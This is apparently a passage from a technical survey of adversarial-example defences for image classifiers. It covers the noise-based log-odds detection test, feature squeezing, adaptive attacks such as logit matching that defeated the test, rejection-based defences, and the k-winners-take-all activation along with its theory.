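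The cone suggests how the test works. Adding noise to an adversarial example gives the same image as adding a noisy perturbation to the original, because the order of addition doesn't matter. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost entirely at right angles to any given direction, so it pushes the input sideways, out of the narrow region and towards the class that surrounds it.

Distances between pictures support the same conclusion. With a budget of 8/255, an adversarial example was on average 0.075 times as far from its original as from the nearest other picture in the training or test set. Roth and colleagues reason that noise should therefore shift the features towards the original class more than towards any other. This is plausible, but closeness in pixels doesn't guarantee it. They present the cone as a conjecture with experimental support, and leave open which properties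 of a network produce it.

Later measurements support the claim that adversarial examples are fragile under noise more clearly than the claim that noise returns them to their original class. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Gaussian noise an input can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. On MNIST and ImageNet, large networks tolerated significantly less noise around adversarial examples than around natural ones. But the paper also reports that noise quite commonly leads to a third, "background" class. The log-odds test could then still flag the input, but the relabelling rule might choose the wrong class.

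### Detection rates against standard attacks

The main experiments used white-box PGD with 20 steps in the ℓ∞ norm. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest perturbation bound at which almost all attacks succeeded, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The attack targeted the network without trying to evade the test.

| Network | Dataset and budget | Accuracy without the test, clean / PGD | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
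|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 96.2% / 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| 7-layer network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.8% / 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| 4-layer network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.5% / 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 76.5% / 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 77.0% / 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 69.2% / 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
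| VGG-11 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 70.1% / 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 73.3% / 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The detection rate stayed nearly constant as the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 1,000. Weaker attacks were harder to detect but also fooled the network less often, so the accuracy after correction stayed roughly the same.

For that correction, Roth and colleagues replaced the simple relabelling rule with a logistic regression for each predicted label. On CIFAR-10, each regression took the nine scores for the other classes and predicted the original class. This did better than the simple rule, especially when several scores were far above their thresholds, but the regressions had to be trained on PGD examples. With them, the wide ResNet classified 92.7% of PGD examples and 96.0% of clean pictures correctly. The figures were 89.5% and 93.6% for the 7-layer network,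 and 67.6% and 71.0% for the 4-layer one. They did not measure corrected accuracy on ImageNet because of the amount of computation required.

They compared these results with adversarial training, which gave the wide ResNet an accuracy of 55.2% under PGD and 87.3% on clean pictures. The comparison favours the test, because PGD used the adversarially trained network's own gradients, whereas the 92.7% was measured against an attack that was not adapted to the defence. The PGD attack may also have been rather weak, since Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% on their adversarially trained wide ResNet with the same budget and number of steps.

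Roth and colleagues also tested whether thresholds and correctors fitted to ℓ∞ PGD would work on examples from two other attacks, using the 7-layer network and allowing up to 5% false positives. The test detected 96.1% of ℓ2 PGD examples at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and the corrected accuracy on them was 92.9%. Against the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, detection fell to 91.6% and false positives rose to 4.8%. The corrected accuracy on these adversarial examples was 77.9%. On clean pictures it was 89.7%, about four points lower than without the test.

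In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier based on the same idea, which improved the detection rate further, and then showed how to bypass the test.

### Feature squeezing and later relatives

The closest earlier method was feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, based on a similar comparison. The defender simplifies the picture, runs the network on both versions, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The total ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete confidence in two different classes. Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification:

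- rounding the colour values to fewer bits;
- replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it;
- averaging similar patches from different parts of the picture.

Their joint detector computes the total for several of these and flags the input if the largest exceeds a threshold.

Feature squeezing measures the size of the change in the probabilities, while the log-odds test also uses the direction of the change and compares it with what is normal for that pair of classes. Logits also reveal changes that probabilities hide when the network is very confident. If the gap between two classes' logits falls from 20 to 10, both probabilities barely change, but the log-odds shift by 10.

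Roth and colleagues compared their results with the published ones for feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 55% of the examples from an iterative ℓ∞ attack, against 99% for the log-odds test. On ImageNet, the figures were 64% and 99%. Feature squeezing did slightly better against the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, detecting 100% of the examples. Roth and colleagues suggest that fitting their thresholds to ℓ2 attacks would have helped.

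The gap of more than 30 points on iterative attacks can't be credited to the method alone, because these numbers don't come from a controlled comparison. Xu and colleagues used different networks, a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples from only 100 pictures per dataset and used half of them to set the threshold. Their iterative attack changed pixel values by about 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the budget Roth and colleagues used, and by about 1/255 on ImageNet, half of theirs. The false-positive rates also differed. Roth and colleagues give 5% for feature squeezing on ImageNet, but that was the target, and the measured rate was 8.3%.

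Xu and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack only on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of pictures when it could change pixels without limit, and on 1% when each pixel could change by at most 0.3 of its range.

Researchers are still proposing detectors that disturb an input and measure how the output changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes a score that rises when a few image transformations change the prediction a lot but the features in the middle of the network only a little. The score needs at most about six transformed copies, far fewer than the full log-odds test.

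Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a simpler noise test to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Their networks only distinguish healthy from diseased, so a single output is enough. They add Gaussian noise to eight copies of the image, take the median change in the output, and flag the image if that change exceeds twice the standard deviation measured on clean images. The test detected 94.8% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks.

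The best noise strength ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 of the pixel range, depending on the network and dataset, but was 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes. The attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image close to the decision boundary, where noise can easily change the label back. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite the "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of their method, but they didn't try one.

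### The defence-aware attack

Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence. At each step, their attack made 100 copies of the current picture, added noise to each from the same source as the test's own noise, and averaged the loss over the copies. PGD then followed the gradient of that average. This is a form of expectation over transformation. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but found that this worked less well.

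| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under this attack, without the test | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected accuracy, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 2.8% | 4.5% | 71.4% | 91.7% / 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 3.6% | 2.8% | 75.5% | 91.2% / 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 14.5% | 4.1% | 81.3% | 69.0% / 56.5% |

The first version of the paper, from February 2019, gives the same numbers but describes a different procedure, in which Roth and colleagues ran PGD from many noisy copies of the picture and averaged the resulting perturbations. This average may not work as well as a single perturbation optimised for all the copies at once, so it matters which attack produced the results.

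Under either description, the results don't support the introduction's claim that even an attacker who knows the defence "cannot evade our detector". On the wide ResNet, 28.6% of the attacked pictures went undetected. The network classified only 2.8% of the attacked pictures correctly, so at least a quarter of all attempts both produced a wrong label and passed the test. The thresholds also allowed more false positives than in the main experiments, and thresholds that allowed fewer would have caught fewer attacks.

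Roth and colleagues took this method from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty. That attack left the dropout detector with a detection rate of only 2%, compared with 71.4% for the log-odds test. But the method suited dropout better, because an attacker on dropout only has to make the randomised outputs agree. The log-odds test compares the noisy logits with the logits of the image without noise, and the averaged loss does nothing to keep the noise-free logits at normal levels.

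Tramèr and colleagues explain that the attack did poorly because PGD drives the network's confidence in the wrong label abnormally high, even though averaging the loss makes that label more robust to noise. Suppose the attack gives cat, the wrong label, a lead of 20 over dog, and under noise the lead falls to 12. The noisy copies are all still labelled cat, but the log-odds have shifted by 8, which would be far above the threshold in the earlier example. To pass the test, an adversarial example needs an ordinary level of confidence as well as robustness to noise, and attacks that aimed for both soon defeated the test.

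## Attacks that defeated the log-odds test, 2019 to 2020

Hosseini and colleagues posted their attack on the log-odds test in July 2019, five months after the first version of the paper that proposed the test. Tramèr and colleagues broke the test independently in 2020, in a study that defeated thirteen published defences, including k-WTA. The two attacks are very similar. Both altered a picture so that its logits matched those of an ordinary picture with the wrong label, whereas earlier attacks had pushed the network towards the wrong label as hard as the perturbation budget allowed.

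### Splitting the statistic in two

The test measures how far noise shifts the log-odds of some other class z against the predicted class y. Tramèr and colleagues rearranged the average shift into a sum of two terms:

average shift = average of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] + [f_y(x) − f_z(x)].

The first term is z's average lead over y on the noisy copies. It is negative as long as y stays ahead, and large and positive if noise often changes the prediction to z. The second term is y's lead over z on the picture without noise, so it measures the network's confidence in its prediction and is never negative. The test then standardises the shift, which doesn't affect the argument.

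In the earlier example of a picture labelled cat, the noise term for dog is 0.5 and the confidence term is 2.0, giving the shift of 2.5. For ship, the terms are −3.4 and 5.0, giving 1.6. The threshold score of 3 corresponds to a shift of 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8, which dog's shift exceeds but ship's does not. To pass the test, an attacker has to keep the sum of the two terms below 1.8 for every class except cat.

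The test flags a picture when noise reduces the lead by more than a fixed amount, so high confidence alone doesn't trigger it. A clean picture on which cat leads dog by 20, and by 19.7 under noise, passes because it loses only 0.3. But noise can remove almost 90% of a lead of 2 before the test flags the picture, and only 9% of a lead of 20. An adversarial example with a very large lead must therefore keep a far greater share of it under noise than one with a modest lead.

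For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the two terms always cancel. Its log-odds are a linear function of the pixels, so noise that averages to zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues point out that confidence and resistance to noise in such a model both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network, one can be high while the other is low, and the log-odds test looks for pictures where this happens.

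### Why the earlier attacks failed

The table gives made-up values for five pictures that a network labels cat, with dog as the other class and 1.8 as the threshold.

| Picture | Confidence term | Noise term | Shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.3 | No |
| PGD example | 20.0 | −5.0 | 15.0 | Yes |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 20.0 | −12.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
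| Example with ordinary confidence and stability | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | No |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it drives up the confidence term. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) independently observed the same excess in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. They call the resulting inputs "over-optimized" because the attack keeps changing them after the network gives the wrong class a probability of 100%. The excess is hidden in the softmax output but visible in the logits, so they built a detector that needs little computation from the logits' interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

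The default Carlini-Wagner attack has the opposite problem. Its examples lie just past the decision boundary, so the confidence term is close to zero, but noise easily pushes them back across it, which makes the noise term large.

The defence-aware attack that Roth and colleagues tried lowered the noise term but left the confidence term unrestrained. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent against this test, because beyond some point a higher loss means more confidence and a greater risk of detection. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore produce a picture that the test flags. The problem was hard to see in the original paper, partly because it reported few statistics other than detection rates.

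### Logit matching

An attacker who wants ordinary confidence can copy it from a real picture. Tramèr and colleagues adapted an idea that Sabour and colleagues had published in 2016, which was to match a network's internal representation of another image. The attack on the log-odds test has three steps:

1. For each class t, pick a clean picture x_t of that class and record its logits f(x_t).
2. For the picture x under attack, pick a target t other than its correct class.
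3. Use PGD to find an x′ within the budget that minimises ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖₂², the squared distance between the two lists of logits.

If the match is exact, the network labels x′ as t, and t's lead over every other class is the same as for the clean picture x_t. Pushing x′ further past the boundary would make the match worse, so the objective keeps the network from becoming overconfident in t.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with the defence's released code, a wide ResNet and a perturbation budget of 8/255, where Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4% detection. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The test flagged 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten combined. They attribute the lower figure to the thresholds, which the defender has to readjust to keep the overall false-positive rate fixed. Using more noise sources made the test much slower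 but no harder to evade.

Those results came from controlling only the noise-free logits. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching objective over noisy copies of the picture to control the noise term as well. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the test's false-positive rate on clean pictures.

The attack works well partly because the test uses few values. An attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture and has to match only ten logits and their averages under noise. Fewer scores give an attacker fewer conditions to meet, although Roth and colleagues had argued that their correcting classifiers would be hard to attack partly because each uses only nine scores.

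Logit matching has since become a common check on other detectors. *On Adaptive Attacks* presents the technique as effective against several defences. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies it to a detector based on the traces that PGD leaves, and acknowledges that changing the loss function breaks one of the conditions the detector depends on.

Logit matching uses the network's gradients, so an attacker who can't see the weights has a harder task. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) evaluated the log-odds test against attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the original training data. These attackers label training pictures by querying the defended network, train a substitute on them, and attack the substitute. Pictures that the test rejects come back without a class label, which leaves the attacker with less data for the substitute. On CIFAR-10,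 the test raised the share of adversarial examples that the system handled correctly by an average of 19.3 percentage points over an undefended network. It was one of only two defences out of nine to gain more than 25 points against at least one attack when the attackers had all the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the average gain was 2.3 points.

### Logit mimicry and the retrained detectors

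Hosseini and colleagues' version, the logit mimicry attack, produces adversarial examples whose logits resemble those of clean images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56. At a false-positive rate of 5%, five times the rate allowed in the original paper's main experiments, the log-odds test detected at most 2.2% of the new examples. Their own classifier-based version of the test, which had outperformed the original against standard attacks, detected at most 1.6%.

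Hosseini and colleagues trained a detector on the new mimicry examples, and the detection rate on these rose to 62.7%. When they attacked the retrained detector directly, the rate fell to 1.7%. They then trained a detector iteratively on attacks aimed at its current version, but it still caught only 2.9% at the end.

| Detector in the ResNet-56 experiments | Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
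| Log-odds test | Logit mimicry | At most 2.2% |
| Classifier based on the same idea | Logit mimicry | At most 1.6% |
| Detector retrained on mimicry examples | Logit mimicry | 62.7% |
| The same retrained detector | Attack aimed at that detector | 1.7% |
| Detector trained iteratively against attacks | Attack aimed at that detector | 2.9% |

The fall from 62.7% to 1.7% shows that the mimicry examples still differed from clean pictures, but that the attacker could remove those differences once a detector used them. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics can't support a robust detector.

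The experiments alone are too narrow to support such a general conclusion. They cover one network, one dataset and one way of retraining, and iterative training may have failed as much because of the training procedure as because of the information in the logits. Other groups have reported success with similar procedures. The detector of Metzen and colleagues stayed above 70% accuracy after training against an adapting attack. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), an attack that alternated between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector cut the detection rate to 50.67%, and five rounds of retraining raised it to 95.74%. In both cases, the detector's own designers tested it with the kind of attack they had trained it against, so neither result establishes that a different attack would fail.

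More generally, a detector that uses only logits, with or without noise, can't separate two pictures whose logits are the same. If an attacker can reproduce the logits of ordinary pictures within the budget, changing the threshold or retraining won't help. Logit matching nearly did this on a second network, the wide ResNet.

But whether the attacker can do so depends on the classifier. On some pictures, a network with adversarial training keeps its correct label against every attack tried so far, and an attacker who can't change the label can't copy the logits of a picture from another class. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a detector based on logits can't be robust when an attacker can set the classifier's logits almost at will.

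### The same test on a robust classifier

Tramèr and colleagues think logit matching would probably fail if the defender ran the log-odds test on an adversarially trained network. They leave open how well the test would then work, and whether an attack that included the confidence term directly in its objective would do better than matching.

Their expectation rests on an experiment in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated pictures and altered the first to bring its features as close as possible to those of the second, the target. They limited the ℓ2 size of the change and measured the remaining distance in feature space. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could get close to the target's features while the altered picture still looked like the original. With an adversarially trained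 ResNet-50, they could get close only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. Without a limit, the altered picture looked like the target to a human.

This is weaker support than it first appears. Engstrom and colleagues matched the features of networks trained on ImageNet data to resist ℓ2 attacks, whereas the attack that broke the log-odds test worked on CIFAR-10 logits under an ℓ∞ budget. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so matching the features also matches the logits, but matching the logits doesn't necessarily match the features. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and many combinations of them give the same ten logits. The attacker also doesn't have to copy a particular picture, because any wrong label will do if the shift stays below the threshold for every class.

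Adversarial training also changes the signal the test relies on. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that such networks have lower maximum logits on average, and smaller gaps between logits, than ordinary ones. PGD would then have less room to inflate the confidence term, and that inflation is what made its examples detectable. The defender would recalibrate the thresholds to the smaller shifts of clean pictures, but an adversarial example might look much like a clean picture the network is unsure about.

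Adding the log-odds test to adversarial training can't make the classifier itself easier to fool, because the test doesn't change the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that several other defences had weakened adversarial training when combined with it. If the test is used only to reject inputs, it can stop some attacks, but it also rejects some clean pictures. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 44.8% of test pictures under PGD at 8/255 when Roth and colleagues measured it, and 54.2% when its designers did. The test would have to catch these mislabelled pictures.

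Roth and colleagues compared their test with adversarial training but never combined the two, and nobody appears to have published results for the combination since. The nearest evidence comes from other detectors. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial training of the classifier improved the AUC of both its own detector and feature squeezing, especially against the one-step fast gradient sign attack. That attack is not designed to evade detectors, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

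*Attack as Defense* (2021) describes a detector that attacks each incoming picture and counts the steps needed to change the label. It flags pictures that need few steps, since these are more likely to be adversarial, but its threshold also flags about 10% of clean pictures. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 limit of 1.6 on changes to the picture, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 72% of the time without the detector and 0% with it. Raising the attack's confidence parameter κ made its examples harder to detect but required larger changes, which soon exceeded the limit, so the attack never succeeded more than 3% of the time against the network and detector together.

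This is the effect a defender would hope for, since an attacker needs confident examples to pass the detector and the robust classifier makes those harder to produce. But the attack adjusted only κ and never optimised against the step count. *Attack as Defense* dismisses optimising against it as infeasible, because the step count has no gradient and searching without one would mean running further attacks at every step, but attackers have often found substitutes for missing gradients.

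Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, used one in their own evaluation. Their defence searches for a small change that alters the prediction and rejects the picture if it finds one. It resembles the log-odds test but uses a short PGD search instead of random noise. On CIFAR-10 the search takes ten steps and may change each value by up to 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. They chose this radius so that the defence rejects about 5% of the clean pictures that the network classifies correctly.

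To evade the defence, their attack looks for a picture that the network puts in the same wrong class with high probability both before and after the defender's search. The search isn't differentiable, so the attack runs it normally but substitutes a simple differentiable function when calculating gradients. Chen and colleagues combined this attack with several others and counted the defence as beaten on a picture if any of them worked.

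An error meant that the system misclassified or rejected the clean picture, or accepted an attacked version with a wrong label. At an attack budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence pictures had an error rate of 50.0%, and the same network with the consistency check had 43.3%. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the error rate fell from 50.0% to 42.9%. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, it fell from 89.5% to 82.9% for the first network and from 84.9% to 78.1% for the TRADES network.

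A gain of about seven points is plausible given how the check works. To pass it, an attacked picture must lie at least 1.4/255 beyond the decision boundary. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 therefore has about 6.6/255 left to reach the boundary, which is still enough for many pictures. Random noise is worse than a gradient search at finding a nearby boundary, so the log-odds test might gain less, although it uses the size and direction of the shift as well as the label.

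The measured robustness of an earlier rejection method depended heavily on the attack. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained a network to estimate the probability it gives to the correct class, and used both this estimate and its ordinary confidence to decide what to reject. They reported better robustness with several kinds of adversarial training, including under adaptive attacks. Under the attacks of Chen and colleagues, however, the method had an error of 51.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly worse than rejecting pictures based on low confidence alone.

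## k-winners-take-all activations as a defence, 2019

At about the time the log-odds test appeared, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) at Columbia University tried to change the classifier itself so that its gradients would no longer help an attacker. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, they replaced ReLU throughout a network with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps a layer's k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can change which values the layer keeps, and the network's output then jumps in a way that the gradient doesn't reflect.

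### Winner-take-all before 2019

The idea of k-winners-take-all comes from models of the brain. In many brain regions, a cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits cells over a wider area. Stephen Grossberg published equations for such circuits in 1973 and again in a 1982 collection. In his equations, the outcome depends on how a cell's signal grows with its activity. If the signal grows in proportion to activity, the circuit preserves the pattern of its inputs. If it grows more slowly, the circuit evens the pattern out, and if it grows faster, the most active cell suppresses all the others.

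*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) extended the winner-take-all network from one winner to K. Each of its N nodes inhibits all the others with a weight of −1 and receives the same external input, 2K − N. If the nodes all start at different values, the K nodes with the largest starting values settle at positive values and the rest at negative values. With K = 2 and starting values of (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1), for example, the first and third nodes end up positive. The output identifies the winners but does not preserve their starting values.

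Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, studied a gate that outputs 1 for each of the k largest inputs and 0 for the rest. He proved that a single such gate, applied to weighted sums of the input bits, can compute any function from a string of bits to one bit. One such gate with k = 1 can also find the largest of n numbers, whereas a feedforward circuit of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough, needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n gates, or 5,050 for a hundred numbers.

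In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2013) trained networks with a version of winner-take-all in which the winners keep their values. They divided each layer into blocks of two units, passed on the larger value in each block, and set the other to zero. They called this local winner-take-all (LWTA) and hoped it would reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. They trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and tested them on 0 to 4. The error rate was 6.1% with LWTA and 16.6% with ReLU.

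In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) kept only the k largest values across a whole hidden layer, the same function that Xiao and colleagues later used without citing them. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and Makhzani and Frey wanted it to do so with few active units. Researchers still use the function for this purpose under the name TopK, for example to study how language models work internally in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025).

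### The activation function

For a layer with values y₁, …, y_N, Xiao and colleagues define

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise.

If two values tie for last place, the layer keeps the one with the lower index. Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fixed the sparsity ratio γ instead of k, and set k = ⌊γN⌋ (γN rounded down). A layer with 65,536 values and γ = 0.1 keeps 6,553 of them. They used one γ for the whole network because choosing a different one for each layer brought no clear gain.

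A convolutional layer produces a separate grid of values for each of its filters. Xiao and colleagues joined these grids into one list and chose the k largest values from it, which worked better than choosing them separately within each grid. Finding the k largest of N values takes time proportional to N, as applying ReLU does, so the change adds little computation.

The table applies four functions to the values (0.8, −0.2, −0.4, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9). Max-pooling and LWTA split them into three pairs. Max-pooling, a standard way to shrink a layer, outputs only the largest value in each group.

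| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.8, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 |
| Max-pooling | 0.8, 1.7, 1.1 |
| LWTA | 0.8, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0 |
| k-WTA with k = 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 |

ReLU and max-pooling are continuous, so a small enough change in their inputs causes only a small change in the output, whereas LWTA and k-WTA are discontinuous. Under k-WTA, whether a value of 0.8 is kept depends on the other values in the layer. If 0.9 is the smallest value kept, 0.8 is set to zero, but it would replace 0.9 if it rose just above it.

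### What happens when a winner changes

Suppose a layer has the values (0.9, 0.2, 0.51, 0.50, −0.3) and k = 2, so the first and third units win. If a small change in the picture lowers the third value to 0.49, the fourth unit replaces the third as a winner. Suppose a unit in the next layer gives the third unit a weight of +4 and the fourth a weight of −4.

| | Third and fourth values | Joint contribution with k-WTA | Joint contribution with ReLU |
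|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.51 and 0.50 | 4 × 0.51 = 2.04 | 2.04 − 2.00 = 0.04 |
| After the change | 0.49 and 0.50 | −4 × 0.50 = −2.00 | 1.96 − 2.00 = −0.04 |

With ReLU, both units contribute throughout and almost cancel, but k-WTA lets only one contribute at a time, so the sum changes by more than 4.

The swap occurs when the two values are equal. If x* is their common value, W_i the weights that the next layer gives to the unit dropping out, and W_j the weights for the unit coming in, the next layer's input jumps by

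(W_j − W_i) · x*.

In the example, the jump is (−4 − 4) × 0.50 = −4. The jump grows with x*, the kth largest value in the layer when the swap occurs. A smaller γ means a smaller k and so a larger kth value, so each swap causes a larger jump.

Before the swap, the gradient of the joint contribution with respect to the third value is 4. An attacker who extrapolates from it would expect lowering the third value by 0.02 to reduce the contribution by 0.08, but the contribution actually falls by 4.04. The gradient calculation treats the current winners as fixed, so it leaves out the swap.

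A k-WTA network is a linear function of its input as long as the winners in every layer stay the same. It therefore consists of many linear pieces, each covering a region of the input space. Unlike the linear pieces of a ReLU network, these generally don't meet at the edges. Xiao and colleagues describe the gradient as undefined, which is true only on the boundaries between regions. An attack almost never lands exactly on a boundary, so it nearly always gets a gradient, but that gradient may be accurate for only a tiny distance.

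### How dense the jumps are

The defence depends on there being a boundary close to almost any picture. The first theorem of Xiao and colleagues concerns a single layer with m inputs and l outputs. Its weights W are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and its added constants are zero. A(Wx) is the set of winners for input x. Multiplying x by a positive number scales all the layer's values equally and doesn't change the winners, so only movement perpendicular to x matters. To measure this movement, they write a second input as x′ = c · (x + d · x⊥), where c is a scale factor, x⊥ is a vector of length one perpendicular to x, and d is the distance moved along x⊥ before scaling.

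The theorem states that if

l ≥ C · (m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

for a sufficiently large constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ every x′ with d² / ‖x‖₂² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. (The formal version first sets aside weight matrices with unusually large rows, which occur with a probability of at most 1%.) A wider layer satisfies the condition for a smaller β, so shorter sideways steps are guaranteed to change the winners.

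The proof has three steps:

1. Fix an angle and take one input x′ at that angle to x. Many of the layer's values lie near the cut-off between winners and losers, and moving from x to x′ shifts each of them by a random amount. The probability that the winners all stay the same falls exponentially as γl grows.
2. Cover the infinitely many inputs at that angle with a finite set of points. In a wide enough layer, all these points have different winners from x, by a margin that also covers the inputs between them.
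3. The inputs that share a given set of winners form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If an input at a wider angle had the same winners as x, the line from it to x would pass through an input at the fixed angle that also had them. By the second step, no such input exists.

The guarantee is too weak to cover the networks in the experiments. The first layer of a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 outputs. A perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and an image with values near the middle of the range has a length of about 28, which gives β ≈ 0.004. With γ = 0.1, and with C set generously to 1, the theorem would require a layer of about 120 million outputs. The theorem also assumes random weights, but training changes the weights, and a convolutional layer reuses the same few weights across the whole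 image.

In practice, winners probably change much sooner than the theorem guarantees, because many of the 65,536 values will lie very close to the cut-off. But the theorem requires only one winner to change, and one swap among 6,553 winners may have little effect on the next layer. Xiao and colleagues argue that a slight change in an early layer can reorganise the winners in later ones. The theorem covers only a single layer, so the support for this claim comes from their experiments.

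Makhzani and Frey had argued that keeping only the k largest values could make features more stable under small disturbances. Suppose an input is a positive combination of k of the layer's weight vectors, each of length one, where the largest coefficient is z₁ and the smallest is z_k. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two weight vectors. Makhzani and Frey proved that the layer selects exactly those k vectors if kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁). Under that condition, a clear gap separates the winners from the losers, so a small disturbance leaves the winners unchanged. With 6,553 winners, μ would have to be below 1/13,000, which is far too small for random weights in 3,072 dimensions. Whether k-WTA makes a network stable or erratic therefore depends on the number of winners and how similar the weight vectors are.

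Even a network with dense jumps can have adversarial examples, because the theorem covers only which units win, not which label the network gives. A picture surrounded by thousands of small linear regions may well be near some in which the network gives the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues thought adversarial examples may be unavoidable in accurate networks, and sought a network in which they are "evasive rather than eliminated".

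### Why training still works

Xiao and colleagues trained their k-WTA networks without difficulty, although changing a weight can also swap winners, which might be expected to disrupt the gradients used in training as much as those used in attacks. They offer their second theorem as an explanation.

Take any number of training inputs x₁, x₂, …, no two of which point in the same direction. The theorem states that if the layer is wide enough, then with high probability

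A(Wx_i) ∩ A(Wx_j) = ∅ for all i ≠ j,

so that no unit wins for two different inputs. In a very wide layer, the winners for an input are units whose weight vectors happen to be both long and closely aligned with it. A weight vector can't be closely aligned with two inputs that point in clearly different directions.

If no two pictures share a winner, training can adjust the weights for one picture without affecting the others. Xiao and colleagues use this separation to prove that one random k-WTA layer followed by a linear output can reproduce any set of training labels. For each training input x_i with label z_i, they choose one of its winners and give that unit an output weight of z_i divided by the unit's value on x_i. All other output weights are zero. Of the chosen units, each input activates only its own, so the output is exactly z_i. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but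 not that gradient descent will find them.

In the formal version of the theorem, k stays fixed as the layer grows, so the sparsity ratio γ shrinks towards zero, whereas the experiments kept γ at 0.1 or 0.2. At γ = 0.1, each image's winners make up a tenth of the layer, so at most ten images can have sets of winners that don't overlap, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice and describe them as weakly correlated.

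Their more practical explanation is that the training loss sums over many pictures. They expect a weight update to change the winners for only a few, so the jumps hardly affect the total. They did not prove this, but the loss of a k-WTA ResNet-18 was largely smooth when they plotted it against changes in the weights. An attacker works on one picture at a time, so the jumps don't average out in the same way.

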